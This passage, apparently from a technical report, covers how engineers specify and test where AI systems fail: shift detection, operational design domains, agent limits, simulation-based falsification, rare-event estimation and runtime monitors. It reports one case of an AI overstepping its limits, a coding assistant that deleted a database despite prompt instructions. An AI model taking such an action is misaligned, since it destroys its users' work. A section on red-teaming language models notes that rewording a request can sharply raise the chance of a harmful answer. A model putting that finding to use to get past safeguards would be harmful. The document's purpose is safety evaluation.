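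Besanson tested the method on a shift in conversation length. The task was to predict an upper limit on the number of tokens in a chatbot's next reply, so that an agent could tell whether it could afford the call. After calibration on short conversations, the fixed method had 98.8% coverage on long ones, against a target of 90%. Its limits were too high, so it would have refused calls that the agent could afford. The adaptive method, with a step size of 0.02, had 90.0% coverage. This was expected because, over the 29,314 replies from long conversations, the bound guarantees average coverage within 0.2 points of the target. The test concerned costs and did not measure whether the replies were correct.

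Thresholds set on short documents can also miss too many errors in long ones, which contain more sentences that can be wrong. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) flags sentences in medical summaries that the patient's record does not support. The target is to miss an unsupported sentence in at most 15% of documents. With thresholds set on short documents, the miss rate for long documents was 17.5% in one of five datasets and below 15% in the other four.

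Adaptive conformal inference would be much harder to use for the correctness of summaries than for the length of chatbot replies, because someone has to read the record to find out whether a summary is correct. The length of a reply is known as soon as the chatbot finishes.

### What a repair costs

After an alarm, the insurer can reweight its old labelled claims or collect new labels. Priye and colleagues tested both remedies on the virtual assistant's requests, aiming for 90% of the answers served to be correct.

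Their label shift raised the share of requests that fit none of the known categories to 30%. For the concept shift, they again made confident right answers wrong, this time in larger numbers:

| Shift and repair | Served answers that were right | Served share |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift, no repair | 75.3% | not reported |
| Label shift, reweighting with the exact frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Label shift, reweighting with estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |
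| Concept shift of 5%, fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift of 10%, fresh labels | nothing served | 0% |

The middle column leaves out runs in which the system served nothing, while the served share includes them.

Reweighting restored the required accuracy only when the researchers supplied the true frequencies, which a company would have to estimate. It could not correct the concept shift, because the inputs had not changed and so every weight stayed at 1. Fresh labels worked at 5%, but the system then handed over about half of all requests. At 10%, no threshold passed the test in any run. An insurer in that position would have to decide every claim by hand until it had a better model.

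### What 50 fresh labels can do

Simple recalibration needs fewer labels than a test of this kind. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Li and Yang recovered most of the lost calibration with 50 labelled examples from the new setting. They refitted a temperature or a similarly simple correction, an approach that depends on the model still ranking cases well after the shift.

This is plausible when the error is large and uniform, because 50 cases are enough to estimate one number roughly, but they are too few to confirm that calibration is good. If 40 of 50 answers are right, the true accuracy could easily be 11 points above or below 80%. A random sample of 50 claims would be enough to show that flags at 90% confidence are right only half the time, but not that they are right 85% of the time. It would also include only about five tractor claims if tractors make up a tenth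 of the total.

The correction also has to suit the shift. Platt scaling can undo the label shift that raised the share of real fraud among flags from 50% to 79%, because it adds a constant to the log odds as well as rescaling them. That shift multiplied all odds by 3.86, so the constant needed is the natural logarithm of 3.86, or 1.35. Temperature scaling cannot undo this shift because it only rescales the log odds, which leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged.

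Neither correction can distinguish between cases with the same score. After the court ruling, 35 of every 100 claims scored at 0.20 were fraudulent. Recalibration would move all 100 to 0.35, which is right on average but gives customers who concealed damage the same score as those who had none to conceal. To tell them apart, the insurer has to retrain the model on claims decided under the new rule, possibly with new information such as earlier repair bills.

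### Outcomes that come late or never

Outcome alarms, adaptive conformal inference and recalibration all depend on knowing what happened. Even if every outcome eventually becomes known, the first ones can be misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 new claims are fraudulent. After a month the insurer has settled 60 honest claims but only one fraudulent one, because fraud takes longer to prove. The fraud rate among settled claims is then 1 in 61 (1.6%), so even a well-calibrated model would seem to overestimate fraud badly. The insurer can avoid this error by comparing claims of the same age, or by waiting until nearly all the claims from a given month have been settled, but this delays the alarm.

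Some outcomes never become known. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. If its model starts to underestimate the risk of default for some group, the bank finds out when loans go bad, but if the model overestimates the risk, the bank refuses good customers and its records don't show the mistake. The insurer has the opposite problem. It investigates the claims that the model flags and pays the rest, so it learns about false accusations but not about missed fraud.

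The model's own decisions determine which outcomes become known, so more data of the same kind would not help. The insurer can fix this by auditing a small random sample of unflagged claims as thoroughly as it investigates flagged ones. Suppose it audits 200 of 10,000 unflagged claims and finds six frauds. Each audited claim represents 50, so the estimate is 300 missed frauds, with a plausible range of roughly 110 to 640. Similarly, the bank can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise refuse, perhaps in small amounts to limit losses.

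The choice has to be random, because if loan officers picked the most promising of the refused applicants, the model would look more pessimistic than it is. Appeals also reveal some outcomes, but people who appeal are not a random sample either. The insurer may audit some types of claim more often than others, as long as every claim has some chance of selection and it weights the results accordingly. If it audits 2% of car claims and 10% of tractor claims, each audited car claim stands for 50 and each audited tractor claim for 10.

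Audits provide unbiased evidence but few outcomes. If the insurer runs adaptive conformal inference on a random 2% of 10,000 claims, it gets 200 updates instead of 10,000. With a step size of 0.01, the bound on the average error widens from 0.9 percentage points to 45, which is too wide to be useful. A step size of 0.1 reduces the bound to 5 points, but a single miss then cuts the requested error rate from 10% to 1%, and the prediction sets suddenly become much larger.

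## How can the conditions under which a system fails be written down?

A statement such as "the fraud model is bad at blurred photographs" is hard to test because it specifies neither the amount of blur nor the error rate that counts as bad. Structural engineers write down failure conditions more exactly, and much of their method applies to AI.

### Performance functions

Engineers describe the conditions under which a system fails with a performance function, or limit-state function, *g*(*x*). It is negative for operating conditions *x* under which the system fails and zero on the failure surface. For a beam, *g* can be strength minus load. A beam that can bear 12 tonnes has *g* = 2 under a load of 10 tonnes and *g* = −1 under 13 tonnes. On a chart of strength against load, the failure surface is the diagonal line where the two are equal.

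The size of *g* shows how much margin is left, but Gerasimov and Vořechovský note that some functions return only "failure" or "safe". A fraud flag can be assessed only in this way, because it is either right or wrong.

Some systems can also pass on one run and fail on the next under the same conditions. Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability analysis of non-deterministic models using stochastic emulators*, describe such a system by its probability of failure under fixed conditions:

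s(x) = P(g(x, Z) ≤ 0)

Here *Z* stands for everything that affects the result but is not on the list of conditions. For a wind turbine of a given design, *Z* could be the exact pattern of the wind. The failure surface is the set of conditions at which *s*(*x*) equals a stated limit.

AI systems usually need this second version. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) points out that a trained classifier that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same input every time. But a short list of conditions never describes an input completely. Two claims with equally blurred photographs differ in many other ways, so the model may be right about one and wrong about the other. A language model's answers can also vary for the same input, because it usually chooses its tokens partly at random.

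Suppose the insurer requires that at most 5% of flags be wrong. It records two conditions, the months since training (*m*) and the blur of the photographs (*b*) on a scale from 0 to 10, and finds that the percentage of wrong flags is

s(m, b) = 1 + 0.25m + 0.5b

The failure surface is the line where this equals 5, or *m* + 2*b* = 16. The model meets the requirement for 16 months with perfectly sharp photographs and for six months at a blur of 5. At a blur of 8, it is at the limit from the first day.

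The limit on a system's failure rate should depend on how much harm a failure can do. Pai discusses a system that warns pilots on the ground when they approach a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because pilots also look out for the signs. Aviation guidance allows one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. From this figure, safety engineers calculated that the part of the system that recognises signs may cause a lost warning on at most 2 flights in 10,000.

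The overall error rate is the average of *s*(*x*) over the conditions that occur, so it depends on how common each condition is as well as on the failure surface. Suppose that four months after training, 90% of flags come from claims with a blur of 2, where 3% of flags are wrong, and 10% come from claims with a blur of 8, where 6% are wrong. The overall rate is 3.3%, so the insurer meets its requirement on average, but not for customers with blurred photographs. If 80% of flags came from the blurrier claims, the overall rate would rise to 5.4%, even though the failure surface stayed the same.

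### The operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which designers intend a system to work, whereas a failure surface shows where it fails. Designers can write an ODD before the system exists. The term comes from automated driving, where the standard SAE J3016 defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers designed a driving system, including restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and required features of the road or traffic.

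*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines such conditions in measurable terms for a self-parking car. Rain is classed as light below 0.25 centimetres an hour and heavy from 0.77, and the thickest of five grades of fog is defined as visibility below 60 metres. Anyone with the right instruments can then check whether the car is within its limits.

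However, separate ranges are often too simple. If the insurer's ODD allowed up to 12 months since training and a blur of up to 4, it would include photographs at both limits, where 6% of flags are wrong. Lowering the time limit to 8 months would exclude these, but also perfectly sharp photographs at 12 months, where only 4% of flags are wrong. An ODD therefore has to state how its conditions interact.

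Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance learn such interactions from simulated runs with a decision tree, which produces if-then rules. A person still needs to review the rules because they can conflict. For the same light, fog and sun, one published rule places all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is not too much rain.

Aviation already had a similar concept, the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work. In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of its machine-learning part. The ODD needs more detail because engineers use it to select training data and later to monitor inputs.

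*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a component's specified operating conditions differ from both the conditions it meets in use and those its model is designed for. The specification for the component, which is used during take-off, covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the component is used at speeds up to Mach 0.5. There are also too few recordings of take-offs below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level.

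A chart of speed and altitude shows those gaps, but it doesn't show a condition that the operational design domain (ODD) leaves out. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lie within every listed range but would fall outside the ODD if it included one more parameter. The farmer's tractor claim would be an example if the insurer's ODD covered claim size and photograph quality but not vehicle type.

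EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate that an ODD is complete, which includes testing the system across all relevant conditions. Stefani (2026) points out that this is hard because the ODD is often just a list. Ten conditions with five levels each give almost 10 million combinations.

Even a complete list of conditions would leave the system's accuracy undefined, because accuracy also depends on the mix of conditions. In an example from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), two testers work within the same domain but measure 94% and 86% accuracy for the same classifier, because one tests it mostly on cats and the other mostly on dogs. Wiesbrock therefore wants an operational design domain (ODD) to state how often each condition occurs.

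### Specified conditions, training data and model scope

A model can fail inside its operational design domain (ODD) and work outside it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ODD from the training distribution, which is the kind of data the model learned from, and from the model scope, which is the set of inputs on which a particular model is actually accurate enough.

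They illustrate this with a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Its ODD requires a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, clear daylight and no fog or rain. The aircraft must also be inside a "landing cone", which limits its position and attitude. For example, it has to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and may roll by at most 10 degrees.

The original dataset did not match this specification. Only 64% of its 12,212 synthetic images were inside the landing cone, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

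They then tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, some taken from outside the cone. A predicted box around the runway counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.7. Overlap minus 0.7 is therefore a performance function with a margin, like strength minus load.

The network made an error on about 20% of the images. The results imply an error rate of about 20% inside the cone and 22% outside it, so the specified boundary barely separated success from failure. This was a small network trained on only 22 runways, and a better one would presumably make fewer errors inside the cone, but writing an ODD does not make a model work inside it.

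An image can fall on different sides of the three boundaries:

| Image | Inside the ODD | Similar to the training data | Inside the model scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear approach, runway found | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similar approach, runway missed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear approach, unusually bright image, runway found | Yes | No | Yes |
| Light fog, runway found | No | No | Yes |

The last case was common. When the researchers added light artificial fog to the test images, the network was still right on 76% of them. Their automatic check would also have accepted these images, although the written ODD excludes fog. The dataset had no weather records, so the check could only compare the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing cone. Enforcing the fog limit in operation would require a way to measure fog.

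Nobody can write down the model scope in full, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input. Tests can only sample it. The model scope is also specific to one model, so it could change when the insurer retrains, even if the ODD stays the same. On the failure surface, *s*(*x*) is the share of inputs arising under conditions *x* that fall outside the model scope.

### Can anyone specify what a model has to learn?

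Dario and colleagues acknowledge a basic objection to ODDs, which is that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain in which the system must work. For example, if they could list every way a runway can look, they might not need a network to find it.

One approach is to describe the conditions of use, which is easier than describing the task. Satellite positioning can show whether the aircraft is in the landing cone, even though nobody can define a runway in pixels. Likewise, the insurer can't list every form of fraud, but its files contain the vehicle type, the country and the size of the claim. However, easily measured conditions, such as whether the aircraft is in the landing cone, may have little to do with the model's errors.

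Engineers can also set limits on the inputs themselves. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes an operational design domain (ODD) for a model that inspects photographs of welds. It limits the brightness of the image and allows the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction and displaced by up to 5 millimetres. Such limits suit a fixed camera in a factory better than photographs that customers take with their phones.

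### Deriving the domain from data

Another answer is to let recorded data define the domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center:

1. Collect recorded conditions that belong in the domain, and any that are known to lie outside it. Set some of the inside points aside, and merge near-duplicates among the rest so that repeated recordings of one situation don't enlarge the domain.
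2. Place a kernel around each remaining inside point. This is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. Isolated points get narrower kernels.
3. Combine the kernels into one score, the affinity, which is 1 minus the product of all the values (1 − kernel). If two kernels give a new condition 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give it almost nothing, its affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
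4. Choose a cap on the affinity of the known outside points, such as 0.01. If a point exceeds it, shrink the kernel that contributes most, and repeat until every outside point is below the cap.
5. Use the points set aside in step 1 to choose a membership threshold. With a 10% budget, a new point from the same source has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly excluded. This is split conformal prediction applied to conditions instead of answers.

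Drawing a convex hull, the tightest outline without dents around the inside points, would be easier than using the kernel method, but it fills in any holes in the domain. In a test on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the researchers removed one region from the domain. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of new points from that region. The kernel method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once it also had examples of outside points.

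They also tested the method on the vertical and horizontal parts of the collision-avoidance system, whose true domains they already knew. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were in the true domain. But at the threshold for a 10% budget, it accepted only 59% of the points in the true vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one. These rates are consistent with the budget, which applies to points from the same source as the recordings. The test points were spread more widely and covered large areas that the recordings never reached.

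The method also performs worse when there are many conditions and little data. In an artificial test with five conditions, the default kernel width and a fixed threshold of 0.5 produced a region that overlapped with the true domain by less than 3%. A different width raised the overlap to 59%.

A more basic limit is that the method finds where data are dense, whether or not the system is safe there. If the insurer has thousands of claims with blurred photographs, the derived domain will include them even if the model gets most of them wrong. If vehicle type is among the recorded conditions, the domain will exclude a rare vehicle even if the model handles it well. The result is therefore closer to the boundary of the training data than to a failure surface, which requires knowing where the model was right. Christensen and colleagues present it as one piece of evidence for a wider safety case,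 to use alongside expert knowledge.

### Specifying an agent

For a language-model agent, what people ask it to do and what it can change matter more than weather and altitude. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents such as Claude Code, which have broad tools for open-ended tasks, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools they need. Domain-specific agents are much easier to specify.

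The definition of failure has to cover more than the final result. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) describes a task by the requested end state, a test of whether the result is acceptable under the task's policy, a safety condition on the whole sequence of actions, and a budget. An agent that pays a customer the right amount has still failed if it opened another customer's medical file along the way.

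Aviation guidance contains an example of such limits. In EASA's concept paper, an "allocation scheme" is the full set of tasks that may be given to an AI system. A system that manages altitude might have access to the flaps, thrust and autopilot, but not to functions unrelated to altitude. An "allocation pattern" is the part of this set that the system controls at a given time. For example, the system might control the flaps during the initial climb but only monitor and manage speed during cruise. A proposed new issue, published in June 2026, extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026).

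*Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (2026) adds that designers should specify which sources count as authoritative, what each tool is for and how the agent should handle errors. A specification for the insurer's claims agent might look like this:

| Condition | Limit | How to enforce or check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Private car claims up to €500, no decisions about fraud | Route other claims to staff |
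| Tools | Read the policy, request documents, propose a payment | Provide no other tools |
| Data sources | The signed policy and the official price list determine the amount | Check the sources behind each proposal |
| Languages | German and French | Detect the language, and test both |
| Task length | At most 20 steps | Stop the agent and hand over the claim |
| Irreversible actions | None without a person's approval | Block the action until someone approves it |

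The last row requires classifying actions. *Callability Is Not Operability* divides operations into read-only, reversible, compensatable and irreversible. Looking up a policy is read-only, and changing a claim's status is reversible. A mistaken payment is compensatable if the insurer can recover the money, and disclosing a customer's medical records to a stranger is irreversible.

Software can enforce the limits on tools and approvals whatever the model does. This is safer than relying on instructions in the prompt, which did not stop Replit's coding assistant from deleting a database. Enforcing limits on languages and task length doesn't show that the agent is reliable within them. An agent that software stops after 20 steps may still be unreliable on 20-step tasks.

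These limits therefore have to come from a failure surface. Suppose any failed step ruins the task, steps fail independently, and the insurer accepts failure on 5% of claims. If 0.2% of steps fail in German, the agent can take up to 25 steps per claim. If 0.5% fail in French, it can take only 10, and at the permitted 20 steps it would fail on 9.5% of claims. Real agents sometimes recover from mistakes, and one early mistake can cause several later ones, so the insurer would have to measure failure rates on complete tasks of different lengths in each language.

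## How are those failure conditions found and tested?

Engineers usually look for failures in simulation, because real use reveals them slowly and at someone's expense. The insurer could build a simulator for its claims agent that submits invented claims, blurs an invoice or makes the price list fail to load, and then checks the payment. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, treat the system as a black box, which means running it without analysing how it works inside. They describe three tasks:

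- Falsification looks for any conditions under which the system fails.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure that the conditions of use are most likely to produce.
- Failure probability estimation calculates how often the system will fail in use.

Of the three tasks, only falsification can be done without knowing how often each condition occurs. The other two need a model of those frequencies, built from records or expert judgement, and an error in that model carries over into their results. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification, probability estimation and formal methods, which prove properties of a system mathematically.

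### Searching for any failure

When failures are rare, nearly every random test passes and testers learn little from each one. Optimisation methods make better use of each test by measuring how close it came to failing. For a self-driving car, this measure can be the smallest distance to another vehicle during the run. For a fraud detector, it can be the score behind each flag, since the flag itself is only right or wrong.

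Suppose the insurer's model flags claims that score 0.80 or more, and testers start with a claim that they know is honest. Blurring or darkening its photographs doesn't make it fraudulent, so any flag is an error. The cost is 0.80 minus the score. Simulated annealing, one of the methods in the survey, then works as follows:

1. Choose photograph settings at random and run the model. Say the score is 0.50, so the cost is 0.30.
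2. Change the settings slightly at random and run the model again.
3. If the cost is now zero or less, stop, because this is a failure.
4. If the cost has fallen, keep the new settings. If it has risen, keep them with probability exp(−β × increase), and otherwise go back to the old ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a failure turns up or the testing budget runs out.

With β = 20, the search accepts a change that raises the value it is minimizing by 0.03 with probability exp(−0.6), or 55%. Accepting some of these changes lets it leave settings where every small change raises that value, even though a failure lies further away. Testers often adjust β so that the search accepts about half of all changes.

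One failure is enough to refute a claim that the model never fails under the tested conditions. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the search may have missed the inputs that cause failures. Falsification also does not account for how plausible a failure is, so it may return a photograph so dark that no customer would send it.

### Finding the most likely failure

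Adaptive stress testing looks for plausible failures by training a second program to disturb the system. In the insurer's simulator, this program could choose at each step whether to blur a document, make a tool fail or have the customer correct an earlier statement. It learns by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

1. At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. This is always zero or negative, and rarer disturbances cost more.
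2. If the run ends without a failure, it receives a large penalty, such as −100.
3. If the agent fails, the run ends with no penalty.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in failure earns the highest total reward. Suppose the agent pays the wrong amount if the price list fails to load twice, with a 1% chance each time, and also if a blurred invoice (10% chance) is followed by a customer's correction (5% chance). Leaving aside the undisturbed steps, the two loading failures have a combined probability of 0.01% and a reward of −9.2. The blurred invoice and correction have a combined probability of 0.5% and a reward of −5.3, so the program learns to choose them. The insurer should probably repair that fault first.

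The program may still miss the most likely failure because it can try only some of the sequences. The most likely failure may also account for only a small share of all failures. If 1,000 other sequences each cause a failure in 0.01% of runs, together they cause failures in 10% of runs, 20 times as often as the blurred invoice with a correction.

### Estimating how often failures occur

A simple way to estimate a failure probability is to simulate many runs under realistic conditions and count the failures. With *n* runs and a small failure probability *p*, the relative error (the standard error divided by *p*) is about 1/√(*np*). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures (*np* = 100). If one run in a million fails, that takes 100 million runs, or more than three years of computing at one second per run.

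Importance sampling needs far fewer runs because it makes failures more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the agent fails whenever a customer's file contains two versions of the policy and the price list also fails to load. If these conditions are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent fails about once in a million runs.

1. Choose a proposal distribution, the artificial frequencies to simulate. Here, each condition occurs in half of the runs, so about a quarter of them fail.
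2. Weight each failure by its real probability divided by its simulated probability: (0.001 × 0.001)/(0.5 × 0.5), or 4 in a million.
3. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of runs. If a quarter of the runs fail, the result is 0.25 × 4 in a million, or one in a million.

The relative error is now √(3/*n*), so 300 runs are enough for 10%, instead of 100 million.

This saving depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the agent also fails on a certain type of foreign invoice, which appears in 9 runs per million, and nobody has thought to make such invoices more common in the simulator. The true failure probability is then about 10 in a million. The method is right on average over endless repetitions, but the insurer would use it only once, and its 300 runs will almost certainly contain no such invoice. The estimate will then still be about one in a million,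 with an apparent error of only 10%. If the invoice does turn up in a run without the other two conditions, that single failure has a weight of about 4 and raises the estimate to more than 1 in 100.

Corso and colleagues warn that a bad proposal can be worse than plain simulation. They recommend checking for very large weights, but this check would expose the problem only after the foreign invoice had appeared. Another safeguard is to combine the estimate with one from plain simulation. The cross-entropy method improves the proposal in rounds, shifting it each time towards the failures found so far. Multilevel splitting needs no formula for the proposal. It estimates how often runs come fairly close to failing, then how often variations of those runs come closer still, and multiplies the results. For example, six stages with a probability of one in ten each give an estimate of one in a million.

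### Rare failures in language models

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. The researchers did not try to trick the models. For each request, they first generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

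| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have missed most of these failures, and would have rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe.

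To estimate the probabilities with less computation, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled answers from a proposal, a modified copy of each model that produced harmful answers more readily. They kept the proposal close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by having the original finish an answer that the copy had begun. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

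The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison with plain sampling is a weaker check for the rarest failures. If 10 of 10,000 plain samples are harmful, the true rate could easily be from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison excluded requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by plain sampling.

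Small changes in wording also mattered a lot. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

Risk estimates across many wordings were more useful than an estimate for a single wording. If a share *F* of requests have a risk below some limit, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds it is 1 − *F*<sup>*n*</sup>. For *F* = 99.9% and *n* = 1,000, that chance is 63%. Forecasts from 30% of the rewordings closely matched the results for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both parts.

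The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues did not test agents or models that reason before answering. As with importance sampling in general, the estimate can collapse if the proposal rarely produces some of the likelier failures, even when it produces plenty of others (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use no separate proposal. They sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure, much as in multilevel splitting. Importance sampling can also search over inputs instead of answers, but according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), it often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so gives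 an estimate of zero.

### From scattered failures to a boundary

These searches find individual failures, while a failure surface separates the conditions where a system passes from those where it fails. When only one condition varies and each result is a clear pass or fail, testers can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the range. If a system passes at a blur of 4 and fails at 8, they test it at 6, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. Four tests narrow the boundary to a quarter of a point.

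The insurer's boundary is harder to find because it is the line where 5% of flags are wrong. Measuring an error rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 475 flags at each level of blur. Tests close to the boundary are the most useful for locating it, but they also need the most repetition because error rates of 4% and 6% are hard to tell apart.

When many conditions can vary, testers need a model of the boundary between passing and failing. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of collecting data for such a model. In boundary sampling, testers train a simple model on the results so far and run new tests where it predicts that passes turn into failures. The alternative covers the whole range of conditions and saves time with a surrogate, a fast model that predicts how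 clearly the system would pass or fail each test. For example, if the surrogate predicts a pass by a margin of 0.40 and is usually off by at most 0.10, testers can record a pass without running the system. If the predicted margin is 0.05, they run the system and use the result to improve the surrogate.

In both cases, a rule-learning program then turns the results into readable if-then rules. Jodat and colleagues tried the methods on four benchmark control systems with 12 requirements, and on two industrial systems that take a long time to run. Their own version of the surrogate method used several types of surrogate at once and relied on the most accurate. Its rules predicted passes and failures with an average accuracy of 83%, significantly better than the rules from boundary sampling or random search. Boundary sampling may suffer when a wrong guess from the early tests misdirects the later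 ones.

The rules had an average precision of 72% and recall of 88%. If these figures refer to failures, as is usual, the rules identified 88% of failures, but 28% of the failures they predicted were passes. Such rules are good suggestions for engineers to check, but too inaccurate to serve as a safety limit.

Checking also matters because some failures are spurious. One of the industrial systems was an autopilot that had to reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. A learned rule predicted failure if, for the first 300 seconds, the pilot pointed the nose steeply down and gave almost no throttle. According to the aircraft's handbook, climbing requires more throttle and a nose that isn't pointing down, so the rule described misuse rather than a fault in the autopilot.

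A test method that mostly finds failures of this kind can look very effective while revealing little about the system's main functions. Jodat and colleagues add that systems still need safeguards against invalid inputs, which can come from human error or broken sensors. People can also be too quick to call a failure spurious. An insurer that thought its model was only for cars might dismiss every failure on a tractor claim, even though customers file them.

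### When someone is looking for the failure

The probabilities so far assume that conditions arise regardless of whether they make the system fail. That is reasonable for weather or a customer's old phone camera, but not for photographs a fraudster chooses. If one photograph in a million gets a fraudulent claim past the model, ordinary customers will almost never send it, but a fraudster who has discovered it can send it every time. The risk then depends on whether an attacker can reach any failure and how much effort it takes to find one, not on the average failure probability. An attacker may only need to keep trying. If a language model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, someone who asks 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one.

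Falsification imitates such an attacker, but a failed search doesn't show that a better attacker would fail too. A formal robustness certificate can show this within limits, because it is a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size would alter the model's answer to a particular input.

One way to get a certificate is to calculate with ranges. Suppose an attacker can change the brightness of each pixel by up to 0.1. A pixel of 0.5 then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron that computes 3 × brightness − 1 has a value between 0.2 and 0.8. Carrying such ranges through every layer gives a range for the final score. If its upper end is 0.75, no permitted change can push an honest claim over the threshold of 0.80. If the upper end is 0.85, the result is inconclusive, because the calculation leaves out how neurons depend on each other and the range may include scores that no real input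 can produce.

The ranges tend to widen with every layer, and exact methods soon become too slow. In 2020, Corso and colleagues wrote that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for formal verification.

Randomised smoothing can certify larger networks because it only has to run them. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of the copies give that answer, no change to the image with a total length below σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 99%, the limit is 0.58. Because *p* is estimated from samples, the certificate holds with high confidence but not certainty.

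A change of length 0.58 is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over all of them, the change would alter each by 0.0015, less than half of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Fog or a new camera angle changes an image far more. A certificate also proves only that the model's answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified.

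### Monitors that check each case in use

Since no test finds every failure, engineers can add a monitor that checks each case during operation and rejects those that seem to be beyond the boundary. Dario and colleagues added three monitors to their runway-detection network, one for each boundary they distinguish:

- The landing-cone monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the landing cone.
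- The appearance monitor compares four properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, with the training images.
- The internal monitor checks whether values inside the network are in the ranges typical of correct detections.

The first two numerical columns below are shares of all 2,212 test images. The last two follow from them.

| Monitors | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Served share | Error rate among served images |
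|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Appearance | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| Landing cone and internal | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but mostly by rejecting many images. Rejecting the same number at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of error, compared with the monitors' 9.7. Adding the appearance monitor to the other two reduced the share of images answered by 13 percentage points without making the remaining answers more accurate. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

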